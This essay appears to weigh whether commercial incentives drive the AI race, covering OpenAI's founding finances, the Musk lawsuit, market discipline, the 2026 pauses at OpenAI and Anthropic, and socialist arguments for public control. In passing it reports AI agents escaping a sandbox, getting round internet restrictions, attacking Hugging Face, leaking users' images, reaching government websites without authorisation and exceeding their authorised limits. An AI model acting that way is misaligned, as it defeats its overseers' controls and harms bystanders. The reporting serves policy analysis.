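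Critics answer that the label groups people who disagree about how fast AI should advance, which is what it is supposed to explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist movement, wants governments to shut down frontier AI development, while others given the label want it to go as fast as possible. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes have compared the argument to a conspiracy theory, and point out that some of these movements have left-wing branches. A movement's descent from eugenicists also doesn't establish what its members believe now, or how fast they think AI should advance.

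Gebru and Torres have a good reply to the point about Yudkowsky, because warnings can attract people to the thing they warn against. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, these ideas helped start the race even though one of their main originators wanted to prevent it. That supports a claim about the companies' origins, but it does much less to explain a launch date in 2026, when tens of thousands of people who have never heard the term TESCREAL work on AI products at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

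### What the founders wrote about money

The same documents also contain embarrassing evidence against the founders. Altman's first email in 2015 promised researchers start-up-like pay if the project worked, although a month later he proposed cutting the link between their gains and what they built, to reduce the conflict of interest. That year he also remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

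In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders negotiated over turning it into a for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Around that time, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics" (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*).

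On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they hadn't objected to Musk's demand for control because they had thought their shares were good enough. This fits the profit argument fairly closely, because both had joined OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" but stopped asking who would control AGI once they expected to own part of it.

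Sutskever and Brockman raised their objection at the risk of losing the deal, and Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. The founders had agreed on a draft division of the money but fell out over power. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. They asked Altman why the title mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. A desire to be in command doesn't fit well with either the pursuit of wealth or concern for humanity, and it could also drive a race inside a ministry or an army.

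By November, Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that they wanted a for-profit company. Roytburg reports that days after assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, Brockman wrote that "It would be nice to be making the billions". OpenAI published longer extracts from his notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to show that Musk's lawyers had quoted them selectively. The extracts omit the line about a billion dollars, but they include Brockman's statements that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that he would prefer a non-profit to a merger with Tesla.

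At the trial in May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, that he had put in no money to get it, and that a billion dollars would have made all the work worthwhile. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and he conceded that he had not, according to Local News Matters. Brockman said in his defence that the non-profit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the best-resourced charities in the world. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that AGI's potential value gives companies an enormous incentive to be first, and that safety may come second as a result. He accepted under cross-examination that the incentive would also apply to Musk if Tesla was building AGI.

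The court never decided which motive had prevailed. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal and complained that nobody had ruled on the merits, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, so the witnesses' motives were disputed as well as the founders'.

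A sceptic can say that the record makes the founders' idealism suspect. Someone who would like to be a billionaire has a strong motive to believe that the world will be safer if his own company gets to AGI first. The belief may still be true, but his holding it is weak evidence of anything, because he would probably have come to believe it anyway. Cases in which the belief cost its holder money are more informative.

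Some of OpenAI's founding researchers turned down much higher pay to join in 2015. Facebook had offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, though only verbally, and Sutskever turned down far more money at Google. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 and a small interest in Y Combinator's start-ups. As a charity, it had no shares to give them, so they could hardly have been counting on the fortunes that some of them later made. This is good evidence that the founding researchers were sincere in 2015, but much weaker evidence about their motives in 2017, when shares were on offer and two of the founders admitted that the shares were affecting their judgement.

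Musk himself acted less consistently with his stated beliefs. In 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI to be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, then "action should follow belief". He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't, but he gave $38 million. In Brockman's notes of a conversation with Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, she assumed that Musk would not put his own money at risk or give up on Mars. The next question in the notes is why he wouldn't, if he thought AGI would come first and change everything.

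### Whether belief would have been enough

These beliefs produced a small race without investors. Between 2015 and 2017, OpenAI used tens of millions of dollars in donations to compete with DeepMind for researchers and results. In November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million the following year, and wrote that more money wouldn't yet make it move faster.

OpenAI could not have relied on donations for long. Sutskever thought AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware, and Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise what OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but his private view in 2017 was similar. He saw a clear path to tens of millions in donations and was unsure about more, while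 Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions.

Anthropic got further on money from believers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on the dangers of AI for years, led its $124 million funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, led a $580 million round in 2022. Both men bought shares and could expect a return. But even if belief accounted for every dollar, the two rounds together would have paid for only about two weeks of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026.

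Raising money also depended on belief in AGI. In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were much more interested in investing than donating. Few investors in 2018 would have funded a project with no product unless they believed it might transform the economy. Losing either belief or money would have slowed OpenAI a great deal. If both were necessary, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the responsibility for the race.

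Losing outside investors would have affected Google much less. Karpathy estimated in 2018 that DeepMind cost about $250 million a year, excluding computing, when Alphabet was earning about $20 billion. Alphabet could have kept funding DeepMind from advertising, though perhaps at a slower pace without OpenAI to chase. The believers who turned to investors understood that without outside capital they would have to leave the lead to Google, the company they had set out to beat.

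## The case that markets reward safety, and the slowdowns of 2026

The need for customers can also make a company more careful. A bank that lets an AI agent move its clients' money wants evidence that the agent will follow instructions, and would probably switch suppliers after a serious enough mistake. Believers in market discipline, the pressure towards safety from customers, investors, insurers and courts, conclude that a developer that neglected testing would eventually lose money. The pauses and delays of 2026 are a good test of this view, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models they could have sold.

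### How carelessness could cost money

Anthropic's customers could punish a serious mistake within days. The flexible contracts that make a late model expensive make an unreliable one expensive too.

A developer's reputation also affects whom it can hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it once a few candidates do. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

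Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good. But he suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and if so, rivals will overestimate how much recruits care about it. Recruits can also respond only to what they can see, such as a published safety method, and they rarely hear about a test that a company skipped.

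Anyone harmed by a product can sue its maker for failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants a federal AI law to preserve that liability, even for companies that comply with the law. Insurers can add pressure by charging riskier companies higher premiums. Investors who foresee lawsuits or departing customers can sell their shares at once, so carelessness may lower a listed company's share price long before the company pays any damages.

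### Harms that customers and courts miss

Markets can reward safety only if someone notices a harm, traces it to a developer and gets the developer to pay. A customer who receives broken code notices quickly and knows whom to blame. But users of a model that hides its objectives while doing good work see nothing to complain about, and a criminal who plans an attack with a chatbot is unlikely to reveal which chatbot they used.

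Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and that $50 million of extra testing would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so the testing is worth doing. But if victims could trace only one such attack in four to the model, the company would expect to pay $25 million and would save money by skipping the tests. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the damages, but only up to what the company and its insurers can pay. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but insufficient on its own, and Amodei also considers it insufficient.

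Markets should also protect customers better than bystanders, and the July attack on Hugging Face fits that prediction. Hugging Face was a bystander, and there is little sign that OpenAI's customers punished OpenAI for the attack. Two months later, use of the newly released GPT-6 Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Some business clients may have left quietly, but many people evidently wanted the better model.

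### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, each time after its systems had got round their restrictions. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing models.

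On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run went ahead, an agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the agent's escape also led to a leak of users' images, and that other incidents before the pause included unauthorised access to government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

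The shelved release is better evidence for market discipline than the pauses are. OpenAI found the fault before customers used the model. A model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product as well as a dangerous one, so even a company interested only in money might have held it back. The pauses came after the damage, and the first one did not prevent the incident that led to the second. Learning from accidents may be good enough for failures of this size, but it cannot prevent a first disaster too large to recover from.

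OpenAI's later sales are not evidence that customers rewarded its caution. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely up from two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The Journal blamed the cool reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. If the pauses weakened that model, customers were in effect punishing OpenAI for restraint. But nobody has established that the pauses weakened it, and customers who had lost trust in OpenAI after the incidents would also have spent less.

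OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position. The harm may have been smaller than it looked, because a company short of computing capacity can use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers. Siddiqui reports that Altman suggested a joint voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, when Astra was already straining capacity. The timing doesn't show that the shortage was his reason, and the security incidents were reason enough.

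### Anthropic's six weeks

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Since the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make such risks worse.

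He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, to limit the pace of progress, and he wanted those governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which does not by itself slow progress.

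The company went further on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour follows human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

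Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. She adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities staff.

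On the same rough assumptions as for a one-month delay, a six-week delay would lower a quarter's revenue by about $4.1 billion at the third quarter's growth rate, or $1.1 billion at September's slower rate. Anthropic would not lose that money until the new model was due to go on sale, and it might recover some of it later. The pause in releases costs money sooner. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, but also that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones.

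Sceptics doubt that the delay slowed much. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether it was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent its computing on the later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't check this without access to Anthropic's records, although the embedded evaluators could. Moving senior researchers to security is harder to fake, because it takes them away from work on the next model.

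Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how long the measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo also works, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, his model's median estimate is that the pretraining delay would postpone these capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A delay may therefore be expensive for the company but do little for everyone else's safety.

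### Fourteen days against ninety

The effect of competition shows most clearly in the difference between what Amodei wants the law to require and what Anthropic does voluntarily. To prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement, he wants Congress to bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic will wait 14 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says that he presents this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a broader pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

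Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months and would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer extremely feeble. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the level he fears, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

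Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* treats the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors to keep pace, but a founder with no investors might also refuse to wait 90 days alone. A 90-day wait could erase Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, while a law that bound every company would leave their order unchanged. The gap of 46 to 76 days is therefore a rough measure of competitive pressure, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic fears losing sales or fears that a less careful company will take the lead.

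A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI also argues that a developer that slows down on its own cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same.

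These proposals imply that customers and investors do not reliably reward slowing down. If they did, a careful company would gain by slowing down and would need neither a law nor a pact. Amodei's "Race to the Top" may well work for practices that cost little and impress recruits, but neither chief executive relies on it to reward delay.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Investors appeared to welcome the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, the Associated Press reported. The company's market value grew by about $190 billion that day. A believer in market discipline could take this as proof that markets reward safety, because investors had just heard that the next product would be late.

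But investors had other reasons to buy that Monday. Anthropic joined the MSCI share indices at the close of trading, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Investors were also speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank Baird began covering the company that day with a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Another investor page, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), suggests that investors expect a safety-minded company to fare better under regulation, but calls this an interpretation, not proof.

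The timing also counts against the simple explanation. News of the delay was out before trading began, but the shares opened only 5% to 7% higher, depending on the account, and more than half of the day's gain came later.

Economists judge how investors react to news by comparing a share's move with its usual daily swings, which normally takes months of trading data. Anthropic's shares had traded for only seven days. They fell by more than 10% on the second day as investors sold AI shares generally, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). By 25 November they had dropped to $73.85, below the offer price of $83, according to *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (finanzen.at, 2026). Part of Monday's gain was therefore a recovery. The shares rose by another 8% on 3 December. At most, the episode shows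 that a six-week delay didn't frighten investors away.

Anthropic's listing is weak evidence that investors care about safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, a few days after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The share offering was still the largest on record. Investors may have thought the critics were wrong, or that the dangers were real but would never reduce profits.

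### Rivals that kept releasing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint did not stop the rest of the industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an index of coding ability. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement the day before Amodei asked for a limit on it. Google's customers were evidently not demanding that it follow Anthropic's example.

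OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 after shelving its predecessor, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September. The pauses held back particular models or stages of training but did not stop either company from selling.

Google's conduct is also hard to explain by revenue pressure. It needed a new model in October less urgently than either of the companies that slowed down, because it had Alphabet's advertising income. It may have continued because it saw a chance to gain customers, or because it had suffered no comparable incident. A race for market share could come from its owners' wish for profit or from its researchers' wish to be ahead.

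### Whether the warnings serve incumbents

Some in the industry suspect that the leading developers want rules that would keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules made for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". The suspicion predates the pauses. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay also read as "a positioning statement", and in September he acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

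Much of Amodei's plan would not burden small companies, because he wants the law to cover only frontier developers. A start-up like Argil, which makes video tools, would probably face no new duties. The charge is stronger for companies that hope to catch up. A newcomer would have to pay for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators before it had the sales to cover them, while Anthropic already has all three.

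Amodei also wants Congress to pair the rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, Diario TI reports. Chinese developers sell some of the cheapest competing models, so these measures would protect Anthropic's prices as well as the American lead in AI. But someone who thinks China would build AI less safely could support the measures for that reason alone.

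Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as self-interest. He opposes shielding companies that comply with federal law from lawsuits, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. That would leave Anthropic open to suits from its customers and to rules from fifty state legislatures. A company that wanted protection would ask for a single federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded those who complied from lawsuits.

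OpenAI's plan gives outsiders less power. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plan relies on agreement between developers, with nobody named to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI would therefore be reporting its own distance from a limit it had helped set, and would have a commercial reason to report that it still had room to continue.

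## The socialist case that only non-commercial control can make AI safe

Amodei and Altman both asked for limits that would also bind their rivals, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place. Socialists expect companies to end up in that position, but they think legal limits will fail while profit-seeking owners stay in charge. They conclude that a body that does not seek profit should control frontier AI.

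No single text contains the whole argument, but its steps are these:

1. A company must keep growing and adopting the newest methods, or its rivals will displace it.
2. Competition therefore overrides the good intentions of individual owners and managers, including their intentions about safety.
3. Regulation cannot supply the missing restraint while private owners hold the knowledge, the money and the political influence.
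4. Making AI safe therefore requires taking control of it away from people who seek profit.

The socialist case depends mostly on its claim about regulation. Even if competition caused every shortened test in the industry, public control would be unnecessary as long as a law could restore the tests.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that companies must keep up or go under comes from Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). In his example, a manufacturer makes 12 articles a day and sells them for a shilling (twelve pence) each. Materials and machinery cost him sixpence an article and wages five shillings a day, which leaves him a shilling a day. He then finds a method that doubles output for the same wages. He can cut his price to tenpence to sell the extra articles and still make three shillings a day. On the same figures, a competitor using the old method spends elevenpence on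 each article and loses money at the new price, so he has to adopt the new method too, and once everyone has it, the extra profit disappears.

Marx thought competition also made employers careless of their workers' lives. Capital ignores the worker's health, he wrote, "unless under compulsion from society", and the kindness of an individual employer makes no difference. He cited an 1863 petition in which 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. The owners said they deplored the evils of the trade but that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent them. Amodei's 2026 request for a law follows much the same logic.

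The argument's best-known modern slogan comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. He told Klein in a 2021 interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", as Klein (2023) recalls in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*. Chiang was not thinking of extinction. In an earlier essay, quoted in New Savanna (2022), he wrote that recent advances did not make him worry about a superintelligent AI "waking up", and that he was far more concerned about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon.

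Chiang also describes pressure from customers. In a passage reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he wrote that someone could found a consulting firm that gave only socially beneficial advice, but big companies would keep hiring McKinsey because its advice did more for their shareholders. For the same reason, he expects most companies to choose an AI that pursues shareholder value over one with principles.

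In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely connected this tradition to the fear of extinction. He complained that the left had ignored warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He argued that profit-maximisers would keep imposing risks on everyone else in pursuit of riches, "or simply the glory" of creating superintelligence. One developer at a leading lab told him that its leaders sought profit mainly to raise funds, since they expected AI to make money unnecessary, but that investors then pressed them for profits.

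The trade unionist Dustin Guastella makes an economic case for public ownership in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the public's collective work built AI, that the technology's promise is to make large numbers of workers redundant, and that the investment boom may be a bubble. He adds that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it. These arguments would hold even if every model were perfectly safe. The same is true of the US senator Bernie Sanders's argument in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which bases his plan on the collective knowledge in AI's training data, and of the similar argument in Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism*.

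The fullest argument from safety is a 2026 essay urging the left to take AI's capabilities seriously, on the blog One Thousand Means. The blogger thinks misaligned AI probably results more from an arms race between companies than from the technology itself. The main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. The blogger points out that OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' written reasoning at the time, and predicts that it will probably release models that training had rewarded for the intrusion, because going back to an earlier version would be unprofitable. Haste or carelessness could explain the lack of monitoring as well as greed does, since some kinds of monitoring cost very little.

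Only Lovely and the blogger argue mainly from catastrophic risk. This difference matters because a public owner trying to protect jobs might hold AI back in offices but leave military research alone, while one seeking dividends might speed everything up.

### Whether companies must keep up or go under

Marx's example fits AI fairly well, because a developer that stopped improving its models would soon be competing with free ones. But the manufacturer's competitors in his example lose money as soon as the price falls, while Alphabet and Meta could stay behind for some time by relying on their advertising income, and Anthropic by relying on its cash.

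A socialist can answer that investors react long before a company runs out of cash, as they did when Anthropic's valuation fell in October. But they did not sell when Anthropic announced its six-week delay, so they evidently tolerate some waiting. Competition makes it very hard for a company to stop for years but leaves it some room to test for longer.

The strength of the socialist argument therefore depends on how much companies must slow down to make AI safe. If another month of testing would be enough, private companies can afford it. If Kokotajlo is right that nobody can scale AI safely, these companies would have to give up the business their investors paid for, and hardly any owner with competitors would do that voluntarily.

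In Marx's example, the pressure also comes from competition, which is distinct from the profit motive. A profit-seeking company without rivals would escape that pressure, while a charity selling models in a competitive market would feel it, as OpenAI has. Merging all the laboratories into one private monopoly would end the race between them about as well as nationalising them would. Socialists can correctly reply that a private monopoly would still ignore harms to outsiders, but that is a separate argument for public control, and liability or taxes might also address those harms.

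### What good intentions can achieve

Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and then also xAI's safety adviser, as doubting that intentions "particularly matter" under such intense competition. The claim is false when put that strongly. Anthropic gave up federal business over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later postponed training its next model. A company run by people with different beliefs might have done neither.

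But the sacrifices were limited. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, and Google kept releasing models while its two main rivals held some of theirs back.

Marx recorded a similar episode among the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn. When cotton became expensive, they agreed to shorten working hours in their mills for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The wealthier owners, who wove cloth as well as spinning yarn, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

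Competition had defeated the agreement, as the socialist argument predicts. But the losers wanted a law, as the potters had in 1863 and as Anthropic does now. Private owners do not always resist regulation, and some need it to do what they already intend.

### Whether regulation has to fail

Socialists have good evidence that AI companies influence the rules. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Lovely blames a pressure campaign by the technology industry, although Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it judged models by their size and not by how people used them. Workers' Voice (2026), a socialist group, cites an Associated Press report that Altman would not commit to curbing election spending by AI companies when he met Sanders in June. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical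 of the industry, adds that talk of a race with China makes any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic.

The companies also know more than their regulators. OpenAI's proposed limits on its own models, for instance, rely on measurements that only OpenAI can make.

Governments have nevertheless begun to regulate. Australia is setting up an AI authority, and Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) reports that the new safeguards should include a duty to report risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The blogger considers such laws too weak, and argues that neither New York's RAISE Act nor the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because neither requires companies to monitor unreleased models they run internally. But a legislature could close that gap with an amendment,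 without taking a stake in the companies.

*A Federal AI Authority*, part of Jason Poulos's campaign for Congress in Massachusetts, describes a stricter form of regulation that might require frontier models to be approved before release. Developers would have to prove their models safe through safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, and the authority could later revoke its approval. Approval before release would not have protected Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during testing, so a regulator would have to inspect training as well. Sanders wants a regulator with that power, according to Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a hostile account of his bill. His safety plan is separate from his ownership plan.

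Other critics of the industry also prefer to leave ownership unchanged. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) proposes higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and a legal duty for companies to serve more than their majority shareholders. Even in the socialist press, Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) began with models' growing ability to help novices create biological threats and proposed regulating AI much like the electricity network.

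Marx's own account of Britain's Factory Acts gives advocates of regulation some support. The Acts limited working hours while the mills stayed in private hands, and he accepted that the health of the workers they covered had greatly improved. He also documented how owners got around them. In 1857 inspectors found eight-year-olds working from six in the morning until nine at night, and lawyers used loose wording in an 1860 Act to exclude some workers in the bleaching trade.

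Whether factory laws worked depended largely on enforcement. France passed a factory law in 1841 but left its supervision to the goodwill of businessmen, and Marx says nobody put it into effect. Britain had government inspectors, and one of its Acts barred mill owners and their fathers, sons and brothers from judging cases under it. An AI regulator would need similar independence, and enough technical staff to understand what it was inspecting.

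A socialist can fairly object that overwork killed people gradually, so Parliament had decades to close the loopholes, while a single AI disaster might leave no time to learn. But that risk is a reason to distrust every imperfect form of control, including control by a ministry. Nationalisation would also take time, and the blogger gives the left until 2028 to work out the details.

The record on liability gives the socialist case more support. According to the blogger, Hugging Face took a few million dollars from OpenAI and did not sue, so no court has decided what a developer owes the victims of its agents. But public ownership could make developers even less accountable, because governments can often claim immunity from lawsuits, and a government that owned the only laboratory would be regulating itself.

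A public laboratory would also be exposed to the same political interference as a regulator. The blogger notes that the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter gave the president control over firing the heads of independent agencies. A president who can dismiss a regulator can presumably dismiss the director of a national laboratory, and the blogger concedes that a public project might first need a Supreme Court enlarged with sympathetic judges. Some people ask whether advocates of public control want to hand AI to Trump. The blogger replies that he already controls it, because the executive can decide how any American model is used. If so, the urgent task is to restrain the executive, which both a regulator and a public laboratory would need.

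A government that owns an AI laboratory can decide what it builds, whereas a regulator can forbid a product but cannot easily tell a company what to build. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that public laboratories could aim for useful systems and drop the goal of replacing people with AGI. If the danger lies in that goal, an owner that did not want AGI would be safer than a regulator trying to restrain a company that did.

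### Cause, necessity and sufficiency

People who blame capitalism for dangerous AI may mean that the pursuit of profit adds to the danger, that AI cannot be safe until that pursuit ends, or that ending it would make AI safe. Evidence for the first claim is often presented as if it supported all three.

The easiest claim to accept is that profit adds to the danger. Altman accepted it in 2021, when he said of very powerful AI systems that "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". Lovely made only this claim in the heading of his discussion of the subject, "Capitalism Makes It Worse". Vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026), in *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, warn against "unregulated, profit-driven AI", and a reader who agrees could try either to regulate AI or to remove the profit motive.

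A socialist who argues that ending private control is necessary has to rule out every alternative, and the record of regulation does not rule them all out. A government can even halt a rich industry without owning it. In 1942 the United States stopped its carmakers from building civilian cars but left the companies in private hands. The carmakers received war contracts in return, though, whereas AI companies told to stop for years might get nothing and would fight much harder. Public control may therefore be necessary if safety requires a very long halt and private owners are strong enough to prevent one. Neither condition is absurd, but nobody has established either.

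Few socialists claim that public control would be enough to make AI safe. The blogger admits that an AI under democratic control could be misaligned for technical reasons, which would be "still quite bad". Jacobin (2026) also published an argument that public ownership must be democratic, or elites will keep control of the technology. State ownership did not make the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl safe.

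Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, gives a reason in principle to doubt that non-commercial control would be enough. Politics pursues electability in much the same relentless way that capitalism pursues money, so replacing a company with an elected government would replace one narrow aim with another. A socialist can answer that voters are among the people an accident would harm, while a company's shareholders may be a small and distant group. That should make a government more careful about risks to its own citizens, at least those likely to materialise before the next election, but it gives the government much less reason to protect foreigners.

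### States that race and owners that need money

If the United States nationalised its AI laboratories, they would still face competition from Chinese ones. The first two steps of the socialist argument would then apply to governments, since a state can fear falling behind even if it has no interest in profit. Klein, who was sympathetic to Chiang's remark, added that the uses governments might make of AI "make the blood run cold". Non-profits can race too, as OpenAI did when it was a charity with no customers.

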